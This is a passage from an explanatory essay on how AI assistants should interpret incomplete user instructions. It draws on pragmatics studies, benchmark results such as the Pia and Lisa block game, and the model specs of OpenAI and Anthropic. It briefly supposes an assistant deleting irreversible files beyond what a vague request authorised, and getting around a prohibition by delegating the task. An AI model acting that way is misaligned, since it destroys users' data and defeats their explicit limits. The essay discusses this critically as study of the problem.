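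However, an instruction achieves nothing unless someone reads it, whereas a person can get across the grass with nobody watching. Almost everyone who writes an instruction is therefore trying to inform a reader, so people who give no thought to being understood are probably rarer among users than among people in a grid of coloured tiles. This weakens the case for R0, although users who do think about the reader may still do so carelessly.

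*Show or Tell?* reports that teaching through language suffered more than teaching by demonstration when the teacher and learner did not perceive the same things, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. An assistant often cannot see what the user sees, so it has more ways to draw a confident but wrong conclusion from the user's words.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test with language. In the study, 99 people advised imaginary tourists about picking mushrooms. Each tourist would visit one, two or four patches, but the adviser could see only one patch. Advisers used menus to choose either an instruction, such as taking the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as spots adding one point to a mushroom's value. The researchers gave the resulting 2,772 pieces of advice to several artificial listeners.

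The literal listener in this study carries out instructions word for word. If the mushroom it was told to take is missing, it picks another at random. The pragmatic listeners infer what the adviser values but differ in how many patches they assume the advice is for. The table shows the average value of the mushrooms each listener would pick across all possible patches.

| Listener | Average value |
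|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the advice is for one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the advice is for four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, estimates the number from the advice | 0.94 |

All the pragmatic listeners did better than the literal one. Sumers and colleagues cite Milli and Dragan's warning against assuming that people are teaching, and designed their last listener to estimate how widely the adviser meant the advice to apply instead of making a fixed assumption. Among the listeners that made a fixed assumption, the cautious one, which took the advice to be about a single patch, did worse than the one that generalised more widely.

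The average combines very different results for the two kinds of advice. The last pragmatic listener scored 0.42 higher than the literal listener on instructions and 0.07 lower on descriptions. A literal listener learns nothing about other mushrooms from an instruction, whereas a pragmatic listener can infer that spots are probably valuable. The pragmatic listener did slightly worse on descriptions because it allowed for advisers who exaggerate a value to steer the tourist, but people almost always chose true descriptions.

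Obeying instructions word for word also held the literal listener back when it could learn from its own choices. More than half of the instructions named a mushroom that was not the best kind. The literal listener kept taking the named mushroom whenever it was available, even after learning that others were worth more.

These advisers chose from 25 possible messages and knew the exact value of every feature, so the sizes of the gains and losses may not carry over to typed requests. But the large loss from following instructions word for word is consistent with Milli and Dragan's theorem. By definition, R0 does at least as well with a literal human as any other robot, including one that only carries out commands, so the theorem doesn't justify an assistant that goes only by the words.

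## Can an assistant tell what a user expects of it, and when should it ask?

A designer who has to choose one way for an assistant to interpret every user's instructions can only go by how common each kind of user is. An assistant that works with the same person for weeks can also learn from each finished task, which may show whether its last guess about an unstated detail was right. When that history is too short or too inconsistent, the assistant can ask a clarifying question instead of guessing.

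### Learning from earlier guesses

Suppose a user who is filing documents often doesn't say where a file should go, and the obvious guess is the place where the last one went. This guess is right 95% of the time for a careful user, who leaves out the destination only when it is obvious, and a third of the time for a careless one. Both kinds of user leave out the destination equally often, and the assistant starts out thinking this user is equally likely to be either.

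Bayes' rule gives the new probability after a guess turns out to be right:

P(careful | right) = P(right | careful) × P(careful) / P(right)

After one right guess, this probability is 0.95 × 0.5 divided by (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5), or 74%. The assistant then starts from 74% for the next guess.

| Guesses so far | Chance that the user is careful | Chance that the next guess is right |
|---|---|---|
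| None | 50% | 64% |
| One right | 74% | 79% |
| Two right | 89% | 88% |
| Three right | 96% | 92% |
| Three right, one wrong | 63% | 72% |
| Three right, two wrong | 12% | 40% |

A right guess nearly triples the odds that the user is careful, but a wrong one divides them by about 13, because careful users rarely cause wrong guesses. Without the 5% allowance for slips, the assistant would conclude permanently from a single wrong guess that the user was careless.

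The assistant can use this calculation to judge how far to trust the user's omissions, but not to tell what the user expects, because an omission can lead to the same wrong guesses whether the user made it deliberately or didn't notice it.

### How people adjust to a speaker

Human listeners also learn which speakers to trust. Someone who hears "the big..." normally expects a smaller object of the same kind to be nearby. Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) found that listeners stop expecting this after enough experience with a speaker who uses such adjectives when there is nothing to compare. According to Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016), people can generalise from one pair of adjectives to others the same speaker has not yet used.

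Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, studied this in a reference game, and Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, gives the full results. Each of the 97 listeners played with two simulated partners, one after the other. One partner always sent the best message, and the other picked a true message at random. Nobody told the listeners about the difference, but after each round they saw which object the partner had meant. Of the 24 ambiguous rounds with each partner, the pragmatic answer was right in all 24 with the partner who sent the best message and in 16 with the one who picked at random.

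Listeners mostly chose the pragmatic answer with both partners, which made sense because it was right two times in three even with the random one. Their confidence grew with the reliable partner, but with the random partner they increasingly gave the pragmatic answer with low confidence.

A quarter of the listeners did not adapt. Some seemed unable to work out the pragmatic answer, and others gave nearly the same response throughout. Mayn fitted a Bayesian model to the other 72. About half were best described as starting with moderate trust in each partner and judging the second afresh. Many of the others let their experience with the first partner affect how they judged the second.

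People also seemed to learn from whether their own guess had worked, even when the result gave no information about the partner. If only one message fits the intended object, a careful partner and a random one both have to send it, yet listeners became more confident after such rounds. An assistant could make the same mistake if it trusted a user more after every successful guess, including guesses that would have succeeded with any user.

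Telling people that a speaker is literal has a different effect from letting them find out. Listeners who know that a program picks messages at random tend to answer like literal listeners, even though one object is twice as likely as the other. Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, tried to correct this by having 38 of their 79 participants practise listing every message the program could have sent for each object. Those participants got 95% of the lists right, but the practice did not improve their answers. Across all 79 participants, only one consistently gave the right probability at the start, and five did at the end.

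Once these listeners stopped looking for an intention, they also ignored the remaining evidence. A careless user's omission can still make one reading more likely than the others, so an assistant that no longer trusts a user's hints shouldn't treat every reading as equally likely.

### When is a question worth its price?

A second experiment in Mayn's dissertation used instructions for building with coloured blocks, which are closer to what users write. A typical instruction was to build a stack of three red blocks and then a yellow stack beside it, with no height given for the yellow one. The natural guess is that it is also three blocks tall. Each of two simulated speakers gave 20 instructions and left out a colour or a number in 12 of them. The first speaker always meant the natural guess, but the second meant it in only 4 of the 12.

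The 80 participants became more confident about the first speaker's incomplete instructions and less confident about the second's. Their confidence in complete instructions did not depend on the speaker, so they had learned to doubt the second speaker's omissions but not everything else the speaker said. They could also type questions, although they knew nobody would answer. The 40 who asked at least one averaged 5.5 questions to the first speaker and 7.4 to the second.

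In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) turned this task into Build What I Mean, a benchmark for AI models. The first speaker is called Pragmatic Pia and the second Literal Lisa, because a builder can rely only on the literal meaning of Lisa's words. Lisa is closer to a user who leaves things out without noticing than to one who writes for a literal reader, because the second kind of user would state the height.

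A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and a question costs 5. The builder can ask one question per instruction and always gets a correct answer. If q is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns on average:

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, assuming the builder then builds correctly. Asking is therefore better when 20q − 10 is less than 5, that is, when q is below 75%.

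With Pia, a guess is always right and earns 10 points, so a builder who knows her should never ask. With Lisa, a guess is right a third of the time and loses 3.3 points on average, so a builder who has learned this should ask about all 12 omissions. A builder who knows neither speaker may need to ask a question or two first. According to the earlier table, an assistant that starts at 64% should ask once, and can start guessing if the answer matches what it would have guessed.

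The table compares three models with a builder who already knows both speakers. The scores are approximate and are calculated from each model's average accuracy and number of questions over the 40 instructions.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
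| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

None of the models came close to the ideal pattern. GPT-5.1 hardly ever asked, and Gemini asked about almost every omission, whoever the speaker was. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but scored lower because it lost nearly 60 points by asking Pia unnecessary questions. It also got one structure in seven wrong despite having almost all the missing details, so something else must have caused most of its errors.

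Claude asked Lisa one more question on average than it asked Pia, but with only four sessions per model, that difference could easily be chance. In a pilot where questions carried no penalty, models asked about nearly every omission.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

The models' confidence did vary with the speaker. In a separate experiment without questions, Bila and colleagues had the same models rate their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. For incomplete instructions, average ratings were lower with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1 therefore showed the clearest sensitivity to Lisa's unreliability, even though it never asked her a question in the experiment that allowed them.

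This may be partly because the rating task prompted the models to consider their uncertainty in every round, while in the version with questions they had to raise it unprompted. The models Sieker and Zarrieß tested were similarly better at judging answers than at producing them.

The models also seem to have misidentified what was wrong with Lisa's instructions. When Bila and colleagues asked them to compare the speakers, the models answered that Lisa left out more information, although both left out the same amount. A model that attributes the problem to missing information has no reason to treat Pia's omissions differently from Lisa's.

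Asking every time may also hide the difference. A builder who always asks never finds out that a guess was wrong, and can learn about the speaker only by comparing each answer with what it would have guessed. This might explain Gemini's behaviour, but not why GPT-5.1 kept guessing even though feedback after each structure showed that its guesses about Lisa were often wrong.

Newer models have replaced all three, and no results for the newer models on this benchmark appear to have been published, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. Tests of current assistants still need to distinguish noticing that a user is unreliable from acting on it, because a model can do the first without the second.

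### Shorthand that only one side learns

People who work together soon need fewer words. After a few weeks, "the usual clean-up" may be enough instruction for a colleague who remembers what the last one involved. Two recent experiments tested whether people can develop such shorthand with an AI.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs took turns describing ten abstract figures so that the partner could pick them out. Each figure came up five times, and both players learned after each turn whether the choice was right. Pairs of people improved from 81% correct to 93%, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 models improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions stayed at nearly 60 words. Pairs of one person and one model began at 54% and reached only about 70%, with descriptions of about 30 words.

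People mostly compared a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to describe the figure's geometry. People also wrote more for GPT-5 than for other people, as the professionals in Petridis and colleagues' study did when they wrote for an AI. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its wording after a success than after a failure, which makes it hard for the two to develop a shorthand.

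In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 then used about as few words as pairs of people, but the mixed pairs still chose the right figure less often and reused fewer of each other's words.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had partners put pictures of 12 baskets in order four times while chatting freely. When both partners were people, accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets and a person placed them, accuracy started at 85% but fell by about 15 points per round. The model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order and added new details to descriptions that had already worked. When a person described the baskets and GPT-5.2 placed them, accuracy started lower than in any other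 kind of pair and did not improve.

GPT-5.2 also checked its understanding far too often. People usually acknowledged a description with "got it", while the model repeated it in full. In some sessions, the model ended every turn with a question. Some people asked questions to clear up the model's descriptions but eventually gave up.

Pairs of AIs improved in the first study but got worse in the second. Feedback after every choice may have helped in the first, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Zeng and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. More reasoning did not produce steady improvement between two AIs, but they tested each setting on at most two pairs. In both studies, pairs of a person and an AI did worse than pairs of people. A user who starts abbreviating because it works with colleagues may therefore be relying on a shared history that the assistant can see in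 the conversation but doesn't use.

### Finding out what is missing

An assistant can ask a useful question only if it notices that something is missing. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this with 142 factual questions, each in two versions, one complete and one missing its subject. One incomplete question, for example, was "Of which tribe was this chief?", without identifying the chief. For the incomplete versions, five open models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

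Users could rarely tell from the wording that a model had guessed. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Wrong answers contained hedging words such as "might" only slightly more often when the question was incomplete than when it was complete. However, the models were instructed to answer concisely and used little or no reasoning, so they may do better in other settings.

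In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) look at users who leave out goals because they misunderstand the system. In their example, someone tells a banking assistant to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The assistant instead pays immediately from the current account, which leaves the user overdrawn and facing fees.

The researchers gave open models planning problems of this kind. Each model saw the user's false beliefs about the situation, the plan the user expected, and only some of the user's goals. No model asked a question unprompted, but the prompt asked for the goals, which invited an answer rather than a question. With the better of two prompts, the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found all the user's goals in 12% to 52% of problems, depending on the type. Telling models to ask questions first helped a lot in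 some types of problem. But another model that knew all the goals answered in the user's place, and real users may not be able to answer as well.

Counting questions is not enough to tell whether an assistant asks well. *HiL-Bench*, a test for agents that write software and query databases, uses a score that combines two shares: how many of the agent's questions concern a real gap, and how many of the gaps it asks about. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. It has found 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of its questions were useful. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

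2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / (0.80 + 0.08) = 14.5%

Some of these gaps appear only once the agent has started work, so it cannot ask all its questions at the beginning. Scale Labs, which publishes the results, keeps a task only if agents that cannot ask succeed less than 5% of the time and at least one model succeeds 85% of the time when it has all the missing information. Because the tasks are chosen to make asking necessary, the test can detect an agent that fails to ask or asks irrelevant questions, but not one that asks Pia how tall the yellow stack should be.

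A related method from Scale Labs, called LHAW, removes details from complete tasks and rates each one on how much it matters and how easily an agent could recover it. It then runs agents on the incomplete tasks to test which omissions affect the outcome. The first rating corresponds to how bad a wrong guess would be and the second to how likely the agent is to guess right, which are the two things the asking rule depends on.

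### Costs that the block game leaves out

In the block game, every mistake and every question has a fixed price. The rule also works when prices vary. An assistant should ask when:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

A wrong structure leaves the builder 20 points worse off than a correct one, and asking a question loses 5 points, so the builder should ask when the chance of error is above 25%. Suppose a question about an email's tone also loses 5 points, and a wrong guess loses 8 because the user has to rewrite. Asking is then worthwhile only if the guess is more than 62.5% likely to be wrong. If the question is whether to delete the only copies of some invoices, and deleting them by mistake would lose 1,000 points, the assistant should ask even at a 0.6% chance of error.

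So a good record with a user does not justify guessing about everything. In the earlier table, the next guess after three right ones still has about an 8% chance of being wrong, which is low enough to guess about the email but far too high to guess about the invoices.

How much a question disrupts the work also depends on when the assistant asks it. A user who is still at the keyboard can answer in seconds, but an assistant that stops at midnight to ask about a file name may sit idle until morning. Asking several questions at once may be less disruptive than spreading them over an afternoon. If an assistant asks about trivial matters too often, users may start approving whatever it suggests, even when the question matters, as with the invoices.

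Unlike Pia and Lisa, real users can't always give the correct answer. Someone who has never thought about which drafts the auditors need may not know, or may answer carelessly so the assistant will get on with the task. Asking is then less useful, because the question takes time and the assistant may still do the wrong thing.

The block game also shows the builder the intended structure after every attempt. In an office, a user may not discover for months that an invoice is missing, and may never connect it with the clean-up. An assistant that treats silence as approval would count that serious mistake as a correct guess, then rely more on what the user leaves unsaid and ask fewer questions.

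## What should an assistant assume by default?

An assistant works with many users only once and can't ask about every gap in their requests, so it needs a default assumption about why a user included some things and left others out. The right default depends on what the assistant can learn from an omission, which depends on the reader the user had in mind.

### What can an omission tell the reader?

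The following argument is based on how people choose their words, not on experiments. A user who expects a literal reader has to spell out every step they want, because they think the assistant will do nothing else. If they don't ask the assistant to rename the files, they probably don't want new names. The assistant should infer less from the details they do include. "Keep the invoices" may be only a precaution, so it isn't evidence that the assistant can discard the contracts.

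A user who expects a pragmatic reader leaves out whatever seems obvious. They might not mention the invoices even if the invoices mattered a great deal, so the omission is little evidence that they don't matter. Leaving out an unusual request is still evidence that the user doesn't want it. Few people expect a colleague to guess that they want every file renamed by financial year, so someone who wanted that would normally ask.

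In both cases, the assistant should go by what the user believed about it while typing, even if the belief was false. Suppose a user thinks an assistant reads literally when it is very good at picking up hints. The user put no hints in the message, so any the assistant finds are unintended. A skilled assistant can recognise that the user was writing for a literal reader and do what the message asks without adding to it.

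Bayes' rule shows how much an omission should count. Let p be the chance that a user wants a certain step, before the assistant has read the message, and let o be the chance that a user who wants the step leaves it out anyway. If users who don't want the step never ask for it, then:

P(wanted | left out) = o × p / (o × p + 1 − p)

The table uses invented values of o and p. The 50% column could represent sorting the drafts by year, and the 95% column keeping the invoices.

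| The user... | o | Chance the step is wanted if p = 50% | Chance the step is wanted if p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| expects a literal reader and never overlooks anything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| expects a literal reader and overlooks one step in five | 20% | 17% | 79% |
| expects a pragmatic reader and thinks the step is obvious | 90% | 47% | 94% |

If users never overlooked anything, someone who expected a literal reader and didn't ask for the invoices to be kept would not want them kept. But if users overlook one step in five, that person probably still does. The assistant should therefore keep the invoices whatever kind of reader the user expected, but whether it sorts the drafts can depend on the user.

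Unnoticed omissions also make it harder to interpret a user who expects a pragmatic reader. The assistant may assume this user left something out because the answer was obvious, and treat the omission as evidence for the obvious answer. If the user never thought about the matter, the omission isn't evidence for any answer, and the assistant can rely only on its general knowledge of offices and audits.

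### One job, two messages

Suppose the user with the shared folder sends this checklist:

- Delete every file with "draft" in its name.
- Delete duplicates.
- Keep all invoices.
- Sort what is left into one folder per year.
- Finish by Thursday night, because the audit is on Friday.

Another user with the same folder types only "clean up the shared folder before Friday's audit". The table shows what the assistant should do in each case under the argument from omissions.

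| | After the checklist | After the single line |
|---|---|---|
| The audit | Probably explains the deadline | May well be the reason for the job |
| Invoices | Keep them, as instructed | Keep them, although the user did not mention them |
| Receipts and contracts | Keep them, since the line about invoices may be a precaution | Keep them, since auditors may need them |
| Ordinary old drafts | Delete them | Move them to an archive |
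| Renaming files | Don't, because the user listed everything they wanted | Don't, because a user would not expect the assistant to guess this |
| A signed contract with "draft" in its name | Set it aside and tell the user | Keep it with the other contracts |

The signed contract is the hardest case because the checklist covers it, and a user who writes so carefully seems to mean what they write. But the user has probably forgotten that this file is still called a draft. The professionals who wrote long specifications for an AI still hoped it would point out problems, so a detailed checklist is no reason to keep quiet about the contract.

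The checklist also conflicts with itself if an invoice has "draft" in its name. The assistant should keep the invoice, because the user can easily delete it later but may not be able to recover it if the assistant deletes it.

The form of a message is only weak evidence of how the user expects the assistant to interpret it. Someone may have copied a checklist from last year's audit, and a user who expects a literal reading may write a single line because they are in a hurry. An assistant that misjudges the user will do less damage if it makes its boldest guesses only on work that the user can undo.

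### The case for reading literally

If an assistant interprets instructions literally by default, the same words should lead to the same action, whoever types them. A user who gets a bad result can look for the cause in their own message, change it, and expect the change to work. The assistant also avoids misjudging users' motives because it doesn't guess at them. Mistakes are easier to trace too, which matters to a company that has to explain why a file is missing.

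Milli and Dragan's theorem doesn't justify this default, because even its literal robot infers what people want.

A greater difficulty is that many instructions have no literal meaning precise enough to carry out. "Clean up" doesn't specify which files to remove, or whether to delete or move them. An assistant that ignores the context still has to choose, and users may find its choice as hard to predict as one based on context. The assistant that deleted the invoices did not violate the instruction, but an assistant that only sorted the files alphabetically would not have violated it either.

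A literal default also depends on complete instructions from people who tend to overestimate how clear they have been.

Developers can make an assistant more predictable, without making it take instructions literally, by publishing what it will assume when users leave something out. OpenAI (2025) argued for this in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The spec sets defaults for questions such as whether someone who asks for code also wants an explanation, and users and developers can override them. Having the model work out these answers from general principles would be possible in theory, but OpenAI considered it impractical and less predictable for users.

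### The case for reading pragmatically

In conversation, people leave things out and rely on the listener to fill them in. A pragmatic default lets them instruct an assistant in the same way, without first learning what it can't infer. With this default, the assistant also considers the purpose of a job, so it may notice a gap that the user missed.

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) tested whether people prefer replies that address what a user implied. They wrote 30 messages that sought information, sought guidance or expressed a feeling. For example, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is an indirect request for guidance. For half of the replies, they told the model which kind of message it was and what a good reply should do. The model wrote the other half without this help. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, all now old.

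In the main experiment, 84 people rated replies from 1 to 5. Telling the model the user's intent raised the average relevance rating by 0.21 to 0.36 points and the average quality rating by 0.07 to 0.40 points, depending on the kind of message. The gains were smallest for information-seeking messages and could be due to chance there.

In a follow-up, 29 other people compared pairs of replies side by side and preferred the one written with the intent spelled out in 196 of 290 choices (67.6%). But Hota and Jokinen took the ten pairs from cases where earlier ratings of the two versions had differed by more than two points, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would prefer such replies in general. Their significance test also treated the choices as independent, although the same people judged the same ten pairs, so the result is less certain than it looks.

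This study measured the benefit of knowing what a user implied but did not measure the risk of guessing wrong. The models did not have to work out the intent, and doing so is hard even for people. When 51 people sorted the same messages into the three kinds, pairs agreed on about 61% of the messages. GPT-4o matched the most common human answer for 26 of the 30 messages, while GPT-3.5 matched it for only 10, no better than guessing.

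The extra help may also have improved replies for a reason unrelated to implicature. For messages that sought guidance, the researchers told the model to give actionable steps. That instruction could improve a reply even when the user's request was explicit, as in one example message that asked for recommendations.

A model that misread a message in this study would only have written a worse reply, but an assistant that misreads an instruction may delete a file. Hota and Jokinen did not examine such harms, but they warn that systems that look for unstated meaning may infer more than users meant to disclose, or may seem presumptuous or manipulative. For example, an assistant might take "before Friday's audit" as a hint to remove files that the auditors shouldn't see, when the user only meant to give a date.

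### The case for weighing different kinds of user

An assistant can estimate how likely each kind of user is, instead of treating everyone alike, and ask a question when a wrong guess would be bad enough. In the grass example, the better fixed assumption changed when 60% of people taught. In the block game, a question was worth asking when a guess was less than 75% likely to be right. If the estimates are accurate, this approach does at least as well on average as any fixed reading, because the assistant can still choose that reading whenever it is best.

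The assistant can sometimes avoid choosing between readings by finding an action that works under every plausible one. Suppose it doesn't know whether the auditors need the old drafts. The table uses invented numbers to compare the downsides of three things it could do.

| Action | Cost if the auditors need the drafts | Cost if nobody needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts | 100 | 0 |
| Archive the drafts | 0 | 2 |
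| Ask first | 5 | 5 |

If a is the chance that the auditors need the drafts, the expected loss is 100a from deleting them and 2(1 − a) from archiving them. The expected loss from archiving is never more than 2, so archiving is always better than asking. Deleting is better than archiving only if a is below about 2%. The assistant can therefore archive the drafts without a good estimate of a and without disturbing the user.

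Such an action doesn't always exist. If a user asks the assistant to answer an invitation without saying whether they want to go, no reply will suit both possibilities, so the assistant should ask.

The main weakness of this approach is that the estimates are hard to get right. A short request reveals little about the user, and the models in the block game made poor use of what they could learn about each speaker. The assistant also has to judge how much harm a mistake would do, often without knowing the office. If it wrongly assumes the drafts are worthless, it will delete them without asking, even if the rest of its calculation is correct.

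This approach also gives up much of the predictability that makes literal reading attractive. Two colleagues who share a folder could send the same instruction and get different results because the assistant has formed different views of them. Neither would know why, and advice from one might not work for the other.

### The case for showing the interpretation

The three previous approaches don't change what the user believes about the assistant. An assistant could instead tell the user how it interpreted the request. After the clean-up it might report: "I took the audit to be the reason for the job, so I kept all financial records and archived 14 drafts. I deleted nothing." A user who mentioned the audit only to give a date can then correct it. Over several tasks, users can learn what the assistant infers and what they need to spell out.

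A report like this takes less of the user's time than a question, because the assistant doesn't have to stop and wait for an answer. It can also reveal omissions the user hadn't noticed. A user who reads that the assistant set aside a contract with "draft" in its name will see at once what the checklist missed.

The assistant can also show its interpretation before it finishes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking began showing users an upfront plan in ChatGPT in March 2026, so that they could redirect it while it was still working. When a task involves deleting something, showing the user a plan first is much more useful than reporting the deletion afterwards.

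The assistant should state its interpretation rather than hint at it. Nishihata and colleagues (2023), cited by Hota and Jokinen, found that people judge indirect cues differently depending on whether they see a system as an independent agent or as a tool. One user might infer from a folder named "For the auditors" how the assistant understood the job, while another might see only a name.

The approach depends on users reading what the assistant tells them. People who delegate a job often want to stop thinking about it, and a list of 30 assumptions would be no easier to check than the folder itself. The assistant has to pick the few assumptions that would matter most if wrong, which takes the same judgement about users and stakes as deciding when to ask. Models also seldom state their assumptions unprompted, as the study of questions without a subject found.

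An assistant can show users its interpretation whichever other default it follows, and doing so limits the harm when that default is wrong. It can report which gaps it left unfilled after a literal reading, or how it filled them after a pragmatic one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI last revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists no later revision. OpenAI explains in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models now take more consequential actions and need to do more than interpret specific instructions. It wants them to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend and accepting their oversight.

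Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects two extremes. A model that "follows instructions only literally" is least useful in cases its users did not foresee, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism by replacing their judgement with its own.

OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations and leave the decision to the user. If a user asks it to send an angry email, for example, it may point out that they could regret sending it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In the folder case, an assistant that thinks the user would, on reflection, want new file names can suggest them, but shouldn't rename the files based on that prediction alone.

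The Spec also contains parts of all four approaches. Mowshowitz reports that under it, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions and consider other evidence of what the person wants. When a request is ambiguous, the model should satisfy several readings at once if it can, as archiving the drafts does. It should ask for clarification when needed or offer a safer alternative.

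Under new guidance on context, models should use what they know about a user, silently or naturally where possible, without generalising too far or overriding the details of a request. Silent use makes conversation smoother, but it can conflict with showing users how the assistant interpreted their instructions. If an assistant silently relies on last month's conversation to decide which files matter, the user has no chance to mention that things have changed.

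Mowshowitz also objects that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples teach little about hard cases. This is a serious problem for rules on interpretation, because almost everyone already agrees that an assistant should be neither too literal nor too free. Developers need examples mainly for requests where avoiding one mistake risks the other.

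Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company's Claude models should act and why. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. A model that relies more on character has to use more judgement about how to read a request. This can help in situations nobody foresaw, but it makes the model's interpretation harder to predict from the published text. Developers can also change how literally Claude reads requests in their products.

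These documents are weak evidence of what assistants do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### When the words have to be explicit

An assistant needs stronger evidence of intent for some decisions than for others. OpenAI distinguishes between them in the Spec by giving its defaults different levels of authority. A hint can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines. In an example from the October 2025 version, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. User-level defaults apply until someone explicitly overrides them. Mowshowitz reports that the current version keeps both levels.

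In effect, models may infer from context that a user wants to set aside a guideline, but they need explicit words to set aside a stronger default. For example, OpenAI wants its models to approach questions objectively by default. According to Newsroom America, a user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks the user would like it. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style rules and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer.

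An assistant can fairly safely infer a user's style preferences because mistakes are easy to see and correct. If it wrongly guesses from a user's short messages that they want a short report, the user can ask for a longer one.

Irreversible actions need more caution. In September 2025, OpenAI added guidance that models should act only within limits the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, prefer reversible steps, and disclose irreversible ones. The October 2025 version of the Spec gave the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

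The October 2026 revision moved the principle on side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change. Users can now override the principle, but they have to do so explicitly because it is a user-level default. A request to "clean up" a folder doesn't mention deletion, so it is a poor basis for deleting the only copy of a file.

A sensible rule for such actions is to require support from both the words and their apparent purpose. The single line about the audit doesn't justify deleting old drafts, because the user never mentioned deleting them. The checklist justifies deleting ordinary drafts but not the signed contract, since deleting that would fit the wording but defeat the purpose. Under this rule, the assistant would wrongly delete a file only if the literal reading and the inferred purpose were both wrong.

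An assistant should obey an explicit prohibition even when it sees no reason for it. If a user writes "don't touch the finance folder", the assistant should leave the folder alone, even if it suspects the user forgot about the duplicates inside. If the prohibition was a mistake, usually some work is left undone and the user can still ask for it, whereas ignoring a justified prohibition may do lasting damage.

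The assistant should also respect the purpose of the prohibition. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec now tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. The assistant therefore shouldn't have another program tidy the finance folder. It can finish the rest of the job and mention that the finance folder still contains 30 duplicates.
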